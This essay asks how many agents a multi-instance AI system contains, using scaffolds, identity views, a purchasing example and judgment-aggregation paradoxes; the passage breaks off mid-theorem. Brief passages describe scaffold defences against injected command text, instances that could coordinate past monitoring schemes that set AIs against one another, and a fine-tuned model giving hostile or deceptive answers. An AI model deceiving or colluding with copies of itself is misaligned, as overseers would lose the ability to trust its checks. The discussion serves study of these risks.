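# One agent or several? Counting agents in AI systems built from many model instances

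## What a multi-model AI system consists of

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Many AI systems now run such a model several times, give each run different instructions, and use ordinary code to carry text from one run to the next. Programmers use these systems to repair software, companies use them to sort customer queries, and in September 2026 one of them solved a famous problem in mathematics. Engineers usually call them multi-agent systems. The name implies that such a system contains several agents rather than one or none, an assumption that philosophers and lawyers have begun to question.

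### The parts

A model is a trained neural network. Its weights are numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. An instance is one running use of a model, and each instance has a context, which is the text and other input available to it when it produces output. Two instances of the same model share all their weights but may share nothing else. For example, one may have a contract in its context while the other has a bug report.

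In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish two kinds of model instance. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. They draw this distinction because one conversation can move between servers in different states, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. From here on, "instance" on its own means the virtual kind.

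A model on its own only produces output. The scaffold is the program code around it, which passes messages, stores notes, calls tools and combines outputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe how this code runs a loop in which the instance writes a plan and an action, the code carries out the action and feeds the result back into the context, and the instance writes its next step. They use "harness" only for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, but this distinction does not affect how agents are counted.

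Scaffolds vary widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding tools. Some follow a fixed series of steps, while others search a tree of partial solutions and return to the promising ones. The number of tools the model could call ranged from zero to 37. Two systems with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently because of their scaffold code, which contains no neural network.

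A composite system consists of two or more instances and the scaffold that connects them. Often one instance, the orchestrator, divides the task and gives pieces to other instances, the subagents. Orchestrator and subagent are roles, and the same model can fill both. Instances may also share a memory, such as a file or task list that several of them read and write, which lets one instance affect another without sending it anything.

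### One message, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the path of a message in some detail in its developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*. Suppose an orchestrator is working on a program and the login code needs checking.

1. The orchestrator's output includes a request to start a subagent, together with a prompt, for instance to review the files in a certain folder for security flaws. So far this is only text.
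2. The scaffold recognises the request, starts a new instance and assembles its context: standing instructions for a reviewer, descriptions of the tools it may use, the project's general instruction file, and the prompt. The orchestrator's own conversation does not go along. If the prompt leaves out an error message, the subagent starts without it.
3. The subagent runs its own loop. It may open dozens of files, and all of that material stays in its context.
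4. The subagent writes a final message. Before anything else happens, the scaffold scans this message for text that imitates a system command or the start of a speaker's turn. It disarms such text with a backslash and sometimes adds a warning line, but it does not remove or reword anything.
5. The scaffold places the message in the orchestrator's context. By default the orchestrator has carried on with other work in the meantime, so the report turns up at a later turn. The orchestrator may then pass on only a summary of it to the user.

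A subagent receives one prompt and returns one report, which code inspects on the way back. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation so far, so two instances can share a history up to a certain point and have different ones after it.

Instances can also send messages to their peers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of the company's coding tool that gives each instance a mailbox, stored as a file on disk. The code checks every entry and discards malformed ones. It also labels each delivered message as coming from another session and not from the user, because one instance may not give permission on the user's behalf.

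### The main arrangements

In a fixed pipeline, the code sets the order of work in advance. Rombaut's example is Agentless, a tool that locates a bug, writes candidate repairs and then ranks them, with no feedback between stages. Another common pipeline has a planner, an executor and a critic. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that this design uses two or three model calls per step, compared with one for a single agent, and finds that it has no advantage when both get the same number of calls. That result concerns performance and doesn't settle how many agents the pipeline contains, but it is a reason not to infer much from role names such as "planner" and "critic".

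In a system with an orchestrator and subagents, one instance, the orchestrator, decides turn by turn what to start next. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found this pattern in commercial coding tools. Outside those tools, they found that deliberate coordination was rare. Most offices do not run the enormous systems that make the news. A router might, for example, hand a customer's query to a specialist instance along with the entire context, and often only one instance was active at a time.

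In one variant, the orchestrator's plan moves into code. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that start up to 16 subagents at once by default and up to 1,000 in a run. The script holds the loop, the branching and the intermediate results, and the main instance receives only the final answer. The model usually writes the script itself, which Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) presents as the model building its own harness for the task. This makes it awkward to treat the model and the code around it as neatly separate contributions.

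A group of equals has no standing orchestrator, and its members write to one another. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the largest documented case close to this. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's system proved that they can. OpenAI divided its instances into groups and let them communicate within each group. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 instances running at once. The proof took about 88 hours from the first launch, 2.7 million messages and some 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A related result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 instances and about 50 hours. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether some instances directed others within a group. Staff also intervened by giving the groups different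 versions of the problem, moving instances over from other problems, and using a separate tool to gather each group's best ideas and prompt the other groups with them.

In a voting panel, several instances judge the same item and the code combines their verdicts. The coding tool's built-in research command includes voting as one step. It runs web searches, checks the sources against each other, votes on each claim and drops the claims that fail. The instances work in separate contexts because, Anthropic reports, Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them. However, a majority can endorse judgments that contradict one another even when every voter is consistent.

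*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system by a set *A* of agents and a set *C* of permitted channels between them. In an independent system, each agent reports only to an aggregator. In a centralised system, *C* links the orchestrator to each of the other agents. In a decentralised system, *C* contains every pair of agents, so it is much larger. A hybrid system has an orchestrator and some links between peers. Ten thousand instances form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs in OpenAI's group cannot have exchanged a direct message unless the messages went to many readers at once.

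Real systems mix these designs. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a maker of programming software, had set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser and divided them into planners, workers and judges.

### The counting question

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two legal scholars and a philosopher, uses a story to raise the question of how many agents such a system contains. A household assistant offers to speed up the internet connection and starts seventeen copies of itself. Models from other companies join in. Three months later the FBI comes to the house, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network. The question is whether the seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen.

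Engineers count agents by convention, and their conventions differ. Reid and colleagues count each running instance as an agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* defines a single-agent system as one with a single "reasoning locus", so the engineer has to specify the number of agents at the start. Rombaut treats a coding tool as one agent even where it delegates to subagents. In *MyAG*, a framework for building such systems (Zhang, 2026), a whole system can be a single component of another, and one setting in the code determines whether the outer system resets the inner one before every call. Zhang likens the inner system to a tool if it is reset, but describes the result as closer to a multi-agent system if the inner one keeps its memory. Such conventions are fine for logging and billing, but they do not show that the things counted are agents.

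How many agents a system contains at a given moment is a separate question from whether an agent remains the same one over time. OpenAI replaced its model with a further trained version while the mathematics was under way, which raises the question of whether the agents after the swap were the same ones as before. Beckmann and Butlin draw the same distinction between the synchronic side of the problem (at one time) and the diachronic side (across time).

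The other question is whether any of this is conscious, but counting agents does not require an answer. Arbel and colleagues set consciousness aside and ask which entities respond to incentives. Beckmann and Butlin argue that even someone who regards an AI system's beliefs as a useful fiction has to say which outputs belong to the same fictional believer.

### What makes something an agent

For the purpose of counting, an agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to achieve those goals. An international standard that Arbel and colleagues cite has a similar definition, but requires only that the system sense and respond to its environment. Representation is a stronger condition, because a lamp with a motion detector senses and responds to movement in a room without representing the room.

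The definition does not mention bodies or the number of parts. Arbel and colleagues explicitly allow that a collection of entities may be an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says that the large general-purpose models of the time were not agents by themselves, that agency comes in degrees, and that scaffolding can increase it. If this is right, counting models is a poor way to count agents, because part of what makes a system an agent lies outside the model.

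The harder word in the definition is "system", because applying it requires drawing a boundary first. Philosophers call this individuation, which means saying what makes something one thing, distinct from other things and from its surroundings. The other instances are part of the surroundings if the boundary is drawn around a single subagent, but parts of the agent (if there is one) when it is drawn around the whole. The subagent and the whole could both meet the definition at once.

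### A purchasing system

For example, a company has automated some of its buying, and an employee asks for forty laptops. A script starts an orchestrator with the request in its context. The orchestrator looks up suppliers and writes a proposal with a supplier, a quantity and a price. The script passes the proposal to three reviewers. All four are instances of one model, but each has its own context, and the reviewers have different prompts. One is instructed to check the price, another the supplier's record, and the third the budget and the company's buying rules. Each reviewer returns "approve" or "reject" with a reason. The script places the order if at least two approve.

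All four instances can also read and add to a shared notes file, which records, for example, that a certain supplier delivered late in March. After each order the script closes the four contexts, and only the file carries over to the next request.

Such arrangements are ordinary. Anthropic suggests nearly the same panel for checking a change to a program, with one reviewer each for security, performance and test coverage.

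The three conditions are spread unevenly across the parts of this system. The reviewers have descriptions of the purchase in their contexts but can't buy anything. The script can buy, but it represents nothing about laptops beyond the fields of an order form. The orchestrator comes nearest to meeting all three conditions, though it needs two votes before anything happens. The whole system seems to represent suppliers, aim at purchases and place orders, but the same could loosely be said of a well-run set of office procedures, which few people would call an agent.

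Suppose the supplier has gone bankrupt and the laptops never arrive. One reviewer had voted against the deal, the orchestrator had proposed it but not placed the order, and the script had counted the votes correctly. Reid and colleagues warn that finding the fault in such a chain may require reconstructing it afterwards, and that some failures have no single starting point. Who should pay is a further legal question. Goals can be just as hard to locate. If the system picks the same supplier ten times in a row, the preference might lie in the model, in a prompt, in a line of the notes file, or only in how the votes add up. Test results raise the same problem. Rombaut criticizes earlier studies for comparing coding agents that ran on different models, which made it impossible to tell whether a difference came from the scaffold or the model. Similarly, a good score for the purchasing system's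 model, tested alone, would not show how four instances of it behave with a notes file and a majority rule.

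## Same model, same memory, same character: which parts could be agents

The purchasing system has one set of weights, four contexts, one notes file and one script, and each could mark a different boundary for an agent. The system contains one agent if we count by weights and four if we count by contexts. Counting by the notes file gives a different single agent, because the file outlasts every context and would remain if the model were replaced. The character in which all four instances write and the reward that shaped them in training are also candidates, though they are harder to see.

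### Five senses of "the same AI"

Someone who says that two outputs came from the same AI may mean that they came from the same weights, from the same context, or from instances that use the same memory. The speaker may also mean that the outputs share a reward, which is a number that developers use to score outputs in training and that training pushes the model to increase, or a persona, the stable character that a model displays across conversations. These mostly coincide in an ordinary chat with one assistant, so there is little reason to distinguish them there, but in composite systems two outputs can share any one of them without sharing another.

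| Pair | A case with one in common but not the other |
|---|---|
| Weights and context | The three reviewers run on one model, but none has another's context. |
| Weights and memory | The company moves one reviewer to another maker's model, and it still reads the same notes file. |
| Weights and reward | One model plays red, blue and green in a board game, and training scores each colour separately. |
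| Weights and persona | A developer trains a second model to reproduce the first one's character. |
| Context and memory | Tomorrow's orchestrator reads today's notes but has nothing else from today's context. |
| Context and reward | Two instances work on separate halves of a problem, and training scores both on the joint answer. |
| Context and persona | In one long conversation, a helpful assistant gives way to a character that claims to be conscious. |
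| Memory and reward | Two instances share a notes file, but training rewarded one for low prices and the other for following rules. |
| Memory and persona | A cheerful sales assistant and a stern auditor work from the same customer file. |
| Reward and persona | Two debaters write in the same assistant's character, while training rewards each for beating the other. |

Some of these senses have looser and stricter versions. Two models further trained from one original network have a common ancestor but different weights, as with the model that OpenAI replaced midway through its mathematics project. Sharing a context can mean sharing only the words or also sharing activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads. A language model reads from left to right, so two instances of it compute the same activations only up to the point where their contexts first differ. If a model writes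 code and then receives a request in the same context to look for security flaws, its critique draws on the activations it computed while writing the code. If the request instead comes before the code in a new context, only the words carry over. Likewise, the reviewers share only the words of the proposal if their instructions come before it, and each one processes it from scratch.

Reward is the least familiar of the five, but engineers use it to bind instances together. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which presents a training method for multi-agent systems, assumes *K* agents, where agent *k* has weights θ*ₖ*, and a single reward *R* for the success or failure of the whole run. The designer can set θ₁ = … = θ*ₖ* and vary only the role prompts, or can give each agent its own weights. Either way there are *K* agents, but the number of distinct networks can range from one to *K*. A shared reward encourages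 the agents to cooperate, since none of them scores better by letting another fail. But it unites only instances that were trained together. The company in the example bought a finished model and never trained the four instances as a team, so reward cannot be what unites them.

### Weights and the aspen grove

In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah. Pando has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. By some estimates it is the largest organism on Earth, at 6,600 tons. Yet felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so for many purposes each trunk is a tree. Kulveit adds two harder cases: a cutting of Pando planted somewhere else, and a branch from a different aspen grafted onto one of Pando's trunks. Biologists disagree about how to count clonal organisms, but Kulveit argues that we rarely face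 such questions about people. When we read that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, we don't ask whether his body or his mind got there, because if one did, so did the other.

In the comparison, the weights are the genes and each instance is a trunk. Kulveit also considers a model family that keeps its name and character through updates, a character that moves from one model to another, and a loose collective of all similarly trained AIs. Judging by the purchasing system, I think the comparison is most helpful where it doesn't fit.

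In Pando, shared genes and shared roots nearly always occur together. AI systems that share a model, the equivalent of genes, normally have no equivalent of shared roots. Thousands of companies run the same model with nothing connecting their systems. A reviewer that ran on another maker's model but used the same notes file would be like a grafted branch, which shares the roots but not the genes.

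Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. Staging a fight is easy, but a real one is nearly impossible, because whatever plans the right hand's attack also plans the left hand's defence. Kulveit offers the comparison as an aid to intuition. It doesn't produce a count of agents, but it shows why the count matters, since many safety schemes set one AI against another and game theory's predictions for them depend on who the players are. An important difference from the hands is that no reviewer has access to another's context. The reviewers might still coordinate without exchanging messages. Kulveit argues that if an instance predicts how a similar system will act, the prediction is evidence about how the instance itself will act.

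Suppose the laptop supplier also uses an AI system to negotiate, and it runs on the same model as the buyer's. If sharing weights were enough to make the two systems one agent, that agent would be negotiating with itself and hiding its own limit from itself, which is hard to accept. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections by the philosopher David Chalmers to treating the model as the individual. A model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

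Some experimental evidence also suggests that sharing weights does not by itself make instances act as a bloc. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine to 25 agents from up to five model families in two cooperative games and a reasoning test. When the agents could see one another's model-family labels, they clustered by label, although nothing in the task rewarded this, and used 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid the labels, so the grouping came from information about the agents' weights in their contexts. Weights still matter, because all three reviewers will share any blind spot from training, which makes three approvals from one model weaker evidence than three from unrelated models.

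### The instance

Beckmann and Butlin regard the virtual instance as a better candidate than the weights because of how a language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, compute and store a key, which works as an index, and a value, which holds content. At a later token, the model matches a query against the stored keys and draws in the corresponding values. They call these links attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 streams, each carrying 128 numbers.

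Some of this traffic resembles a plan. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin cite, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and then steered the words towards that ending. Beckmann and Butlin use the case against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. In this case, the attention streams carried "rabbit" before the word appeared in the transcript.

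When a system switches models halfway through a conversation, the new model cannot use the old one's keys and values, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. If it took over in the middle of the rhyme, it might well settle on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. Chalmers would count one, a "thread" that runs through the switch. If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, the recomputed states are almost identical, and Beckmann and Butlin think that a single instance can survive the move.

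The instances in the purchasing system exchange text and votes, but no attention streams run between them. Birch thought this limited kind of connection was the only kind inside a conversation. If candidates must be connected by attention streams, the system contains four per order. None of them outlasts the order, so ten orders involve forty candidates. Beckmann and Butlin are looking for minds, though, not agents, and planning the end of a rhyme falls short of having a goal in the world.

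*Context Engineering* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It defines the agent as the software around the model, including the orchestrator, tools, memory and policies, and treats the model as a service that the agent calls. A company can therefore replace the model and keep the agent. On this view, the purchasing system would be one lasting agent, not forty brief ones, which is probably how its owners think of it. But *Context Engineering* also warns that a prompt that works well on one model may give unpredictable results on another. If a new model started approving suppliers that the old one had rejected, it would be odd to say that the agent was the same except for a replaced part.

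### The persona

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) locate the individual in a character that the model simulates. A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds. Modelling the beliefs and aims of people and fictional characters helps it predict what they will write next, so the network learns to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. Marks and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to ascribe goals to the Assistant even if it is a mistake to ascribe them to the network, just as a reader can discuss what Hamlet wants without ascribing those wants to the paper the play is printed on.

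Their best evidence is that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated ones. In an experiment Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave hostile or deceptive answers to 50% of unrelated test questions. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers. The persona account's explanation is that the model took on the sort of character who would slip flaws into someone's program, which is a malicious one. This also explains why the effect disappears if the training prompts request insecure code, since complying with such a request is no sign of malice.

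Marks and colleagues are less sure that the Assistant is the only source of agency. They set out a range of views:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view, the network just runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "router" view, training has produced a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. It might choose whichever one keeps users talking, even if no character has that aim.
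- On the "actor" view, another humanlike persona is playing the Assistant, and may distort the part.
- On the "author" view, the network simulates a whole story, and the plot may lead the Assistant somewhere it never intended to go.

The observations they report support different conclusions. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text with the metadata of a computer file. This doesn't suggest a hidden agent that takes over when the Assistant is absent. In another test, however, the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads", the outcome that led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the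 time. Across 50 variants, the network showed no such preference before its later training.

Beckmann and Butlin describe two further ways of counting minds, both based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is a stretch of one conversation with one persona, so a conversation that drifts from the Assistant to another character contains two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a running model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. Both views work only if personas are distinct, rather than points on a smooth scale. The evidence for this is partial. One study had three open models play 275 roles and found that between four and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation in their internal states. The Assistant and a malicious persona appear to be stable regions in this space that models tend to settle into.

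In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a mystical character, and shifted the stored keys and values from its earlier replies by about 15% towards the Assistant. They asked ten times who it was. The unedited model answered each time that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one that it was a language model. So a persona persists within an instance partly through stored internal states. No such states link separate instances, which is the main objection to the model-persona view. Two instances of one persona can also hold contradictory beliefs at once, because their users have told them different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind with many branches is strange but not impossible. The instance-persona view has a different problem. It treats the new character in a drifting conversation as a new agent,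 even though that character has full access to the old one's memories, whereas we would normally say that a man whose personality changed after a brain injury was the same man.

The reviewers probably all write as the same Assistant. On the model-persona view, the purchasing system then contains one candidate, which is also the candidate in every other company's system that uses the model. On the instance-persona view, there are four candidates, as long as no instance's character drifts. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) allows two systems to have the same "functional self" and still be separate subjects, much as two printed copies of the same novel are separate books.

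Different prompts make little difference to this. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all agents run on the same model, and each receives a profile with a personality such as "Skeptical", a core belief such as "Precision outweighs speed", and a field of expertise. Beckmann and Butlin would call these roles. They cite work in which models played historical figures convincingly while the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. A reviewer instructed to be suspicious of suppliers is therefore most likely still the Assistant, playing a role.

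### How models rate their own boundaries

In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) list six things a model could take itself to be: its weights, a character, one conversation, a scaffolded system with tools and memory, a lineage of successive versions, or all of its running instances together. They argue that the choice affects behaviour. For example, a system that identifies with its weights has a reason to protect them, while one that identifies with a character may care more about what goes into its successor's training. They report that changing the identity a model is given in its instructions can alter its actions as much as changing its goals can.

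A companion piece, *models differ in identity propensities*, describes the rating experiments. The researchers gave a model an identity in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context. They then told it that this identity might change, showed it several alternatives under neutral labels, and asked it to give reasons and rate each possible switch. In the first experiment, 15 models from six companies rated seven descriptions from −2 to +2, with ten trials for each combination. The description of the model as its weights averaged +0.59, and the description of it as a character averaged +0.58. A complete rewording of the weights description also scored +0.58, so the models were responding to more than style. Scores were lower for a plain professional description (−0.02), membership of a research programme spanning several companies (−0.81), a list of rules (−0.96),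 and a description full of contradictions (−1.72).

The second experiment compared the six boundaries with one another and with a one-line control prompt that only called the model an AI assistant. Given the control, 11 of the 13 models rated "character" highest, at an average of 4.1 out of 5, and models favored switching to another identity 84% of the time. But when the prompt assigned any of the six boundaries, models on average ranked that boundary first in 75–96% of trials. Depending on the model, the identity on offer accounted for 22–55% of the variance in ratings, and the identity already assigned accounted for 15–55%. GPT-5.2 never ranked the collective of all instances first, even when the prompt assigned it that identity. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training against certain unhealthy personas.

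These results are better evidence of how easily a prompt can set a boundary than of where the boundary is. The same model will endorse being a single conversation in one trial and a whole lineage in the next. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, found that models may also keep a self-contradictory identity when they could switch to a coherent one, though the pattern was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A self-description can therefore be stable without being consistent or true. Adding one sentence to their prompt would probably get the three reviewers to describe themselves as parts of a single buyer, or as three independent officers. If *The Artificial Self* is right about behaviour, the sentence might also change how they vote, and a designer could then partly create the boundary by describing it.

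### Agents and modules

A sceptic may reply that most of the candidates so far are just components. The computer scientist Goldberg (2024), in *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, argues that many so-called multi-agent systems are single agents with a modular design. One of his examples teaches a user about a topic by calling a retrieval agent, a relevance agent and a summarisation agent. We could instead describe these as three tools called by one agent, and the program would do exactly the same thing. Goldberg considers the usual reasons for speaking of several agents, such as separate prompts, separate skills, different underlying models, parallel running and diverse opinions. He thinks that none of them settles the matter, because a single agent could have all of these.

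In Goldberg's view, whether there are several agents depends on their state. At least some of them must have a private state that the others cannot observe, that persists from one call to the next, and that affects what the agent does. Suppose a verifier checks a coder's work. If the verifier starts afresh each time it receives the code, it works like an ordinary function in a program, which clears its working memory when it returns an answer. If it keeps its earlier comments and its own copy of the previous version, and uses them in the next round, there are two agents, even if they are identical in every other respect. If other agents can read an agent's state, Goldberg would treat that agent as part of them.

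The test is clear and easy to apply, but its result depends heavily on what counts as one call. A subagent that works alone for eight hours, opening files and revising its plans, would be a mere function if its context closed at the end. Beckmann and Butlin mention a television character, an engineer whose captors run many copies of his uploaded mind and wipe their memories every night. Few viewers would deny that he was an agent during the day. Lasting private state is also not enough to make something an agent, since a thermostat with a hidden log has it. Goldberg's test is better at telling two agents from one than at telling an agent from a tool.

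La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) cite Goldberg and make a related complaint in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. They judge the new systems by the standards of multi-agent systems research, which goes back to the 1980s, and find four shortcomings.

1. The agents lack native social behaviour. They react to input and can take the initiative, but developers have trained them to answer users and not to cooperate or compete with each other. One survey that they cite attributes 37% of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents.
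2. Designers build the environment around language models. It usually consists of text, which leaves little room for other kinds of agent, and the models struggle to keep track of who knows what. In one well-known system, two instances sometimes swapped roles by accident.
3. Coordination is mostly sequential and communication is mostly free text. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting asynchronously, in a field with more than 1,400 articles.
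4. Researchers claim emergent behaviour without measuring it. Of more than 60 papers that mention it, only a few define a clear metric.

Some of these criticisms are out of date. Anthropic's tools now let an orchestrator keep working while its subagents run, and *Dr. MAS* trains instances together on a common result. La Malfa and colleagues also acknowledge the reply that a simple orchestrator is enough for most practical purposes. More importantly for counting agents, their criticisms concern how well the instances interact. Four people who cooperate badly are still four people, so poor interaction is not evidence that a system contains only one agent.

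Agency may also be present in the system but not in any of its parts. An effective agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and a way to act. A single person has all four, but separate parts can also supply them if something connects the parts. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the patient's wishes supply the goal and the doctor supplies the rest. A route planner needs a driver to choose the destination and steer. In AI systems, the scaffold connects the parts. In the purchasing system, the employee's request supplies the goal, the notes file and web searches provide information about the situation, the orchestrator plans, and the script acts.

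On this view, the whole can be an agent even if none of its parts is a complete agent. A system could also be good at planning without having any goals of its own, which would be attractive for safety, though a planner might turn out to have some. But it is hard to say where the agent ends. Money is a means of acting, and the company uses it to get a supplier to deliver laptops. If everything that helps carry out the plan is part of the agent, then so are the supplier's vans.

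### The reviewers

Each reviewer has a private context while it considers a proposal, so the supplier reviewer can reject a deal on the basis of a court record that the price reviewer has never seen. But the script closes the context after the order, and the only thing that lasts is a notes file that all four instances can read. By Goldberg's test, the reviewers are therefore functions. Their different prompts don't change this, because a single instance could work through the same three checks from a list.

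The reviewers also don't seem to meet the definition of an agent, because each can do little to bring anything about except vote. A line of code that rejected anything above a set amount might do the price check nearly as well. Private context and a different prompt make the reviewers' judgments separate, but they don't make the reviewers three agents. On the virtual instance view, the reviewers could still be three short-lived minds, if they are minds at all.

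The notes file complicates this verdict. Suppose the other two outvote the supplier reviewer, and it writes in the file that nobody should use this firm again. The next orchestrator reads the note and looks elsewhere. The reviewer has influenced purchases it will never see, through the same memory that, by Goldberg's test, makes it part of a larger agent. A single note doesn't show that the reviewer is pursuing a goal, because that depends on whether it would do this reliably, and by other routes if this one failed.

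Small changes to the design would change the number of agents. The company could give each reviewer a private file that persists between orders, along with tools to question suppliers and put purchases on hold. The supplier reviewer could then follow a doubtful firm for months and act on what it found. That would be a good case for counting several agents. If the company instead put all three checks into the orchestrator's context, there would be one agent at most. The weights are identical in all of these designs, so they cannot determine the count. Running the three original reviewers on three different models would not make them agents. Their mistakes would be more varied, but each reviewer would still be a function that returns a vote.

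## Group agency and the problem of combining judgments

Even if no reviewer in the purchasing system is an agent, the whole system could still be one. Philosophers have long argued over whether groups of people, such as companies, courts and churches, can be agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit made the best-known case that they can, based partly on a voting paradox that three reviewers and a short script can reproduce.

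### When a collective is an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for agency, which closely match the definition used so far: an agent has representations, has goals, and can act on the basis of both. A person who goes to the kitchen because they want tea and believe there is some there meets all three. None of the conditions explicitly requires a brain, so a company might meet them through its records, adopted plans and staff. List's examples of group agents include firms, courts, universities, churches and states.

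Most collections of people are not group agents. List gives the example of the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. They may form lanes that nobody planned, but ascribing beliefs and goals to them as a group adds nothing to an explanation of what they do.

People can also act together without forming a group agent, which the philosopher Michael Bratman calls shared agency. On his account, two neighbours paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, their plans for the job fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their plans don't fit if one plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it blue. The account describes two agents with interlocking intentions and does not require a third. List takes a similar view of workers on strike and of villagers who join forces to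 provide a public good. Such joint action may be part of group agency, but it is not enough for it. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, sets List and Pettit's theory against the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

The reviewers in the purchasing system do not share agency in Bratman's sense, since none of them knows what the others intend. Two subagents that write to each other to divide up a repair come closer. But the purchasing system could still be a group agent because, according to List, members can contribute to a group's action unwittingly. A clerk who stamps forms can do part of a ministry's work without any intention about the ministry's aims.

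### The voting paradox in the purchasing system

Suppose the company rewrites the prompts so that each reviewer answers the same two questions: is the supplier reliable, and is the price fair? The company buys only if both answers are yes, and each reviewer applies that rule to its own answers.

| | Supplier reliable? | Price fair? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
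| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority row breaks the company's rule. Most reviewers accept the supplier and most accept the price, but most reject the purchase. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats an example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's behaviour broke it. If the judges split as the reviewers do, the court finds a contract and a breach but no liability.

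The company therefore has to choose what its script counts. A premise script counts the answers to each of the two questions and derives the decision from the majority answers. Both are yes by two to one, so it orders the laptops. A conclusion script counts only the verdicts on buying. One is in favour and two are against, so it does not place the order, even though the reviewers have given the same answers. The two scripts would usually agree. They can disagree only when the majorities for the two premises consist of different reviewers, so that less than a majority accepts both.

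List and Pettit also describe a harsher case. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three would vote against the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so a majority vote on each premise would commit them to a sacrifice that none of them supports. Similarly, if the company buying laptops added a third question about the budget, a script that counts votes on each premise could order laptops that every reviewer had rejected.

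Counting premises isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of being right on each question, with all errors independent. The probability that a majority of three is right on one question is then 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If the supplier is reliable and the price is fair, the premise script needs two correct majorities, so it buys about 80% of the time. Each reviewer approves the deal only 64% of the time, so the conclusion script buys about 70% of the time. But if the price is fair and the supplier is unreliable, the premise script wrongly buys about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for the conclusion script. A company that worries more about bad suppliers than about missed bargains might reasonably count conclusions.

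### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. They consider a group of two or more members and a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". In the example, P is that the supplier is reliable and Q is that the price is fair, and the company should buy exactly when "P and Q" is true. A procedure takes in every member's judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. The theorem sets three conditions for the procedure:

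- Universal domain: it must work for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: the result must stay the same if the members trade places, so nobody's judgments have special weight.
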